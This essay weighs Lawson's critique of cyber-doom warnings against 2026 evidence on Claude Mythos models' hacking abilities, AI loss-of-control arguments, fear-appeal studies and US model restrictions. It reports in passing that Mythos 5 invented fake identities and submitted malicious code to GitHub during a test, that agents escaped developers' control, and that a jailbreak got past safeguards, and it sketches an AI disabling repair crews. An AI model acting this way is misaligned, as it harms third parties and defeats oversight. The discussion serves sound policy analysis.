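The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had ever completed this takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site. AISI cautions that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that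 a later version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial simulation.

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. Across about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was some seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Several early comparisons did not show this lead because they used tests on which leading models already scored near the maximum. Newport's side has a better case on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily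 checked software that moves data across the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The evidence that most affects Lawson's argument is about how slowly software flaws are repaired. According to the 22 May update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws and could not fix them as fast as the model found them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the backlog existed only because the reports were recent. Still, a large number of known, unrepaired flaws would let an attacker break into many systems at once, and perhaps again after each repair. Lawson's historical cases are least reassuring about this kind of attack. However, nobody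 has shown that an attacker with such a model could use unpatched flaws to cut off electricity for a month.

In July Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had passed two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and the attack harmed nobody because no system in use relied on HAWK.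 But the result does not fit Newport's suggestion that the model was a version of its predecessor tuned to do well on a few tests.

Nothing like a cyber-doom scenario has followed the announcement. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June, and since October it has offered its most capable models to security professionals who qualify for access. The lack of a catastrophe is hard to interpret because it would be expected whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or judged it correctly and the restrictions worked. The sceptics were right to ask for outside tests, and the results were evidence against the claim by some of them that the model was mostly hype.

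### When no one is left to recover

The disaster research is much less useful against fears of losing control of AI. Lawson used it to answer the claim that frightened people would bring down their own society. Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect the AI itself to kill people, which it could do however well they behaved. The magazine Arc quotes Yudkowsky's reason, which is that people are made of atoms the AI can use for something else.

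Unlike storms and power faults, a capable AI system trying to keep control might also react to repair crews, by cutting their communications or waiting until they had committed to a plan. The bomber fleets of the Second World War adapted too, and cities outlasted them, so an adaptive enemy is not enough to prevent recovery. It would also have to be much better at planning than the people resisting it. Every recovery Lawson describes began with survivors, including the one at Hiroshima, where help could also come from outside the city, but extinction would leave nobody to rebuild or send help.

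Sceptics reply that these scenarios assume the capabilities in dispute. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot sets out the usual story, in which AI is already about as clever as people with doctorates and someone then builds a system smarter than the smartest humans. The newsletter Interrupted Thoughts objects that "superintelligence" has no clear definition beyond "smarter than human" and AI that improves itself, and that going from there to a probability of doom relies more on hype than on evidence. The objection is fair, because writing excellent exploits doesn't show that a model could outplan humanity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 95%, as Soares does, needs an argument for each step from one to the other.

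But the reply also shows how far the sceptic has moved from Lawson's argument. Lawson could grant his opponents' premise of a catastrophic attack because he had evidence that society would not collapse as a result. If a sceptic about loss of control grants that an AI system is far more capable than people, has goals that conflict with theirs and can act freely in the world, the sceptic has no comparable evidence that catastrophe would not follow. The dispute then has to be about whether anyone will build such a system and whether its makers could control it.

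Resilience still has some value in failures that stop short of that. AI systems have already escaped their developers' control in small ways, with limited effects so far. In October 2026, Fortune reported on a series of incidents that OpenAI had published about its own agents. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 invented fake identities and submitted malicious code to the software site GitHub during an AISI test. People can investigate incidents like these and change the systems afterwards, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear a failure after which nobody could do so.

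## Whether warnings of doom do harm

Lawson's complaint that doom scenarios produce bad policy does not fit easily with his later claim that they leave ordinary people feeling helpless. In the 2011 paper he wrote that frightening stories seemed to have worked, because Washington now had a cybersecurity "czar", a military Cyber Command and several bills before Congress. His 2016 study of fear appeals suggests that the same stories may help explain why the government had done so little. Both could be true if the warnings moved officials to do the wrong things and left the public passive, but each claim needs its own evidence.

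### War plans and neglected repairs

If people call an intrusion an act of war, they will expect the military to deal with it, even though most "cyberwar" is really crime, espionage or protest. Lawson thought the most important product of this thinking was Cyber Command, whose job was to attack as well as defend, and he expected it to cause trouble. Commentators were already urging it to attack WikiLeaks, which had published classified American documents, and this would have contradicted American support for an open internet. Attacks could also backfire. When the US military took down a jihadist web forum, it damaged uninvolved websites and undermined an American intelligence operation. An enemy that could not retaliate with a cyberattack might use bombs instead, and American officials had not ruled out a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

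Talk of a "cyber-Katrina" encourages a different mistake, in which officials expect the public to panic, put restoring order first, and may stop people from helping themselves. Lawson's main example is the "Internet kill switch", Senator Joseph Lieberman's proposal to let the president cut the country's internet connections to the rest of the world during a large attack. Lawson compared it to the blackouts of the Second World War. Governments imposed most of these on their own cities, usually without misleading enemy bombers.

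His best evidence that exaggerated fear can distort policy also comes from that period. The historian Tami Davis Biddle found that fear of a massive German air attack was a major factor in Britain's decision not to act against Hitler sooner. When the planners' theory failed in practice, they kept it and bombed more heavily and more indiscriminately.

The evidence about cybersecurity is weaker. Lawson shows that doom stories and military policies appeared together, but not that the stories caused the policies. Intruders had been stealing information from government networks, which was reason enough for the armed forces to want a cyber command. Congress never enacted Lieberman's proposal.

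Lawson thought cyberwar planning neglected likelier dangers, including disrepair. He blamed poor maintenance, not sabotage, for the 2003 blackout and the 2007 collapse of a Minnesota road bridge, and he cited a claim that spending on infrastructure security had cut into repair budgets. He would put repair first because it makes breakdowns rarer and gives practice to the crews who handle them. He also wanted to spread authority more widely. Private companies own most of the infrastructure and would be the first to respond, so he wanted the government to support them with incentives, regulation and partnerships rather than try to defend every point centrally. Households could generate some of their own electricity. Local governments could decide in advance which rules to relax in an emergency so that churches, businesses and neighbourhood groups could help.

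These are sensible ways to prepare for a power cut, but they suit software flaws less well, because some of the people responsible for software will do nothing or lack the time. Nobody maintained the abandoned websites that stayed open to PHP2Shell, and the volunteers who received Anthropic's reports of serious flaws could not keep up with them. Somebody with more money and staff has to help in such cases, and that takes some central coordination.

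### Looking the wrong way in 2016

Lawson and Middleton's main example of misdirected attention is Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. In their C4ISRNET article, they argue that constant worry about a cyber Pearl Harbor had made it harder for Americans to see the threats they actually faced. They quote Lewis, who said the country had built a "cyber Maginot Line" around its critical infrastructure, which its opponents easily went around. The original Maginot Line was a line of French border forts that the German army bypassed in 1940. Lawson and Middleton suggest comparing cyber threats to piracy, political warfare or public health rather than to Pearl Harbor.

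The Russian operations looked nothing like a cyber Pearl Harbor. But Clapper had dismissed such scenarios months earlier, so the slogan had not misled every senior official. Lawson and Middleton also studied what people said, not how agencies divided their budgets and analysts. To show that the slogan left the country exposed, they would need evidence that officials missed signs of political interference because they were focused on threats to the power grid.

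### Tweets about *American Blackout*

Lawson, Yeo and colleagues (2016) used a television programme to study how doom stories affect an audience. In October 2013 the National Geographic Channel broadcast *American Blackout*, a drama that imitates mobile phone footage from a ten-day power cut after a cyberattack. Within three days people are looting, rioting and dying. The government takes control of all food and water and eventually has to ask the United Nations for help. Only a family of "preppers" has prepared, with a mountain hideout full of food and weapons, and when the power comes back they are in an armed standoff over their supplies. The programme emphasises how severe the threat is and how likely it is to happen to viewers, but shows no response that works well.

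The researchers collected 16,501 tweets that used the programme's hashtag on the first night and for about 12 hours afterwards. Two coders read a random sample of 1,649 English tweets, about a tenth of the total. Of these, 35.8% expressed susceptibility, 26.3% expressed severity and 20.1% mentioned any kind of response. No tweet mentioned anything an individual could do to prevent the disaster, and 99.1% expressed no self-efficacy. About 16% were fatalistic or avoided the subject.

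Tweets that expressed the threat were much more likely to be fatalistic. The researchers checked this with a chi-square test, which measures how far the data differ from what one would expect if two things were unrelated. The result was 211.54 for susceptibility and 675.17 for severity; values above 3.84 normally count as statistically significant. The researchers concluded that such frightening scenarios can be counterproductive.

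The study cannot support that conclusion, because it had no control group. Nobody knows how fatalistic the same people would have sounded after a calmer programme, or after none. The test also requires independent observations, but 70.2% of the tweets in the sample were retweets. Removing them might not erase the pattern, since the two results would still be about 63 and 201 if the 492 original tweets had the same proportions. The overlap between categories is a more serious problem. One of the researchers' examples of fatalism or avoidance is "If this really happens I can't deal", but anyone who writes that presumably also thinks the disaster would be severe, so the coding probably produced part of the correlation.

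People also joke and exaggerate on Twitter. Lawson and colleagues suggest that the small number of tweets about the threat could mean that most viewers found the story unbelievable, but a viewer who does not mention a danger may still believe in it. Some viewers even seem to have wanted to act. About 7.5% of tweets mentioned a personal reaction to such a disaster, usually an intention to become a prepper. One viewer planned to buy a few gallons of water, which is a reasonable precaution against a power cut.

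The published percentages also contain a mistake. Lawson and colleagues report that 21% of tweets expressed both susceptibility and severity and that 48.8% expressed neither. But the share that expressed at least one should be

35.8 + 26.3 − 21 = 41.1%

which leaves 58.9% with neither. The mistake does not change the argument much, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

### Experiments on fear

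Experiments are better suited to this question because they compare people who receive a frightening message with people who receive a milder one or none. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined results from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

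This contradicts the view, which Lawson and colleagues trace to Aristotle, that too much fear leads to inaction. Their advice about remedies has better support. The average effect was 0.43 when a message included a statement that the recommended action worked or that people could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people to separate the effect of telling people that an action works from that of telling them they are capable of it. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said that the action worked and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it worked. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference, although only one experiment had varied the two kinds of reassurance independently. Even messages that cast doubt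 on the remedy had a positive average effect, of 0.23.

About four-fifths of the experiments in both collections concerned health, and they tested messages that recommended a specific action, such as getting a vaccination or using a condom. *American Blackout* gave its viewers no particular action to take. For environmental topics, where one person's efforts often make little difference, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06. Cyber-doom scenarios are probably more like environmental messages than advice about condoms. Lawson can therefore fairly argue that a frightening story without a believable remedy will achieve less than it could, but the experiments don't support the claim that it makes people give up.

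Researchers have begun to study how people respond to warnings about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk about extinction that March. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults to test whether perceived risk and trust predict support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI. Neither study can isolate the effect of fear, because the Harvard audience chose to attend and heard arguments as well as frightening claims, and a single survey cannot show whether worry leads people to support regulation or the other way round.

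### The government's response to Mythos

Lawson's complaint about centralized control is highly relevant to what the US government did after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Until then the Trump administration had favoured very light regulation of AI. On 2 June 2026 it issued an executive order that let federal agencies screen some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was supposed to be voluntary, and the order ruled out mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

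According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon then told White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic".

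OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June, and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a wider release. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without any law behind it. A president could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a model whose maker competed with a company his family had invested in.

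The administration reportedly completed its rules for reviewing models in August but did not publish them. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the rules. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear which models the rules covered and who was allowed to see them.

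Legal scholars and advocates disagreed about what was wrong with the June order. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it could become a workable system but should have been mandatory. These views are compatible, since Congress could make reviews mandatory and also require officials to follow published rules.

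Lawson had warned of this kind of centralized response, though he expected the armed forces to lead it. The response does not prove that Anthropic had inflated the threat, because independent tests had found the model unusually capable and officials can respond badly to an accurate warning. Conner accepts that the government may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, provided it must disclose its decisions and courts can review them. He objects to secrecy and unchecked power, and that objection would stand even if every warning about Mythos were true.

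### Resilience or restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a general case for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure by relying on a few companies. They would rather strengthen the defences an attacker has to get past, which is close to what Lawson recommended for power grids.

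The Stimson Center makes a similar argument about Mythos. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that openly available models are six to nine months behind the leading ones, so anybody might have a model like Mythos within a year. It also complains that while Washington was restricting models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattack. This is the kind of neglect Lawson feared, although the Stimson Center does not show that the effort to restrict models caused the proposed cut.

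A delay of six to nine months is also a reason to restrict a dangerous model early. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control over who uses an open model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Any decision to hold the model back must therefore come before publication. Defenders can use the delay to repair their systems, as Anthropic intended with Mythos Preview. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right in that case. The delay is worth much less if nobody pays for the repairs, or if the restriction also shuts out the people who would make them.

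The case for restriction is stronger when the feared harm is permanent, like the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because any useful action has to come before it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse by concentrating power and weakening resilience. Both sides warn of mistakes that would be hard to undo, so how far to restrict AI depends on how likely each mistake is.

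### A warning with a remedy

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced an alarming discovery without telling a doom story. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and pointed to an existing remedy, the post-quantum standards. The US government had adopted these standards to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics. Both companies now intend to finish switching their own systems to the standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now as they had planned.

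Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest this is a good way to write a warning, because it tells people the recommended action will work. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent.

Outsiders cannot easily check the reassurance, because the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Official warnings also differed in tone, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if, for example, an attack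 were too expensive to use against ordinary people but worthwhile against state secrets.

The companies have a good reason to keep the methods secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But a hospital or small bank that cannot replace all its cryptography at once then does not know which systems to change first. Lawson warned in 2011 that officials who hoard information make it harder for others to protect themselves.
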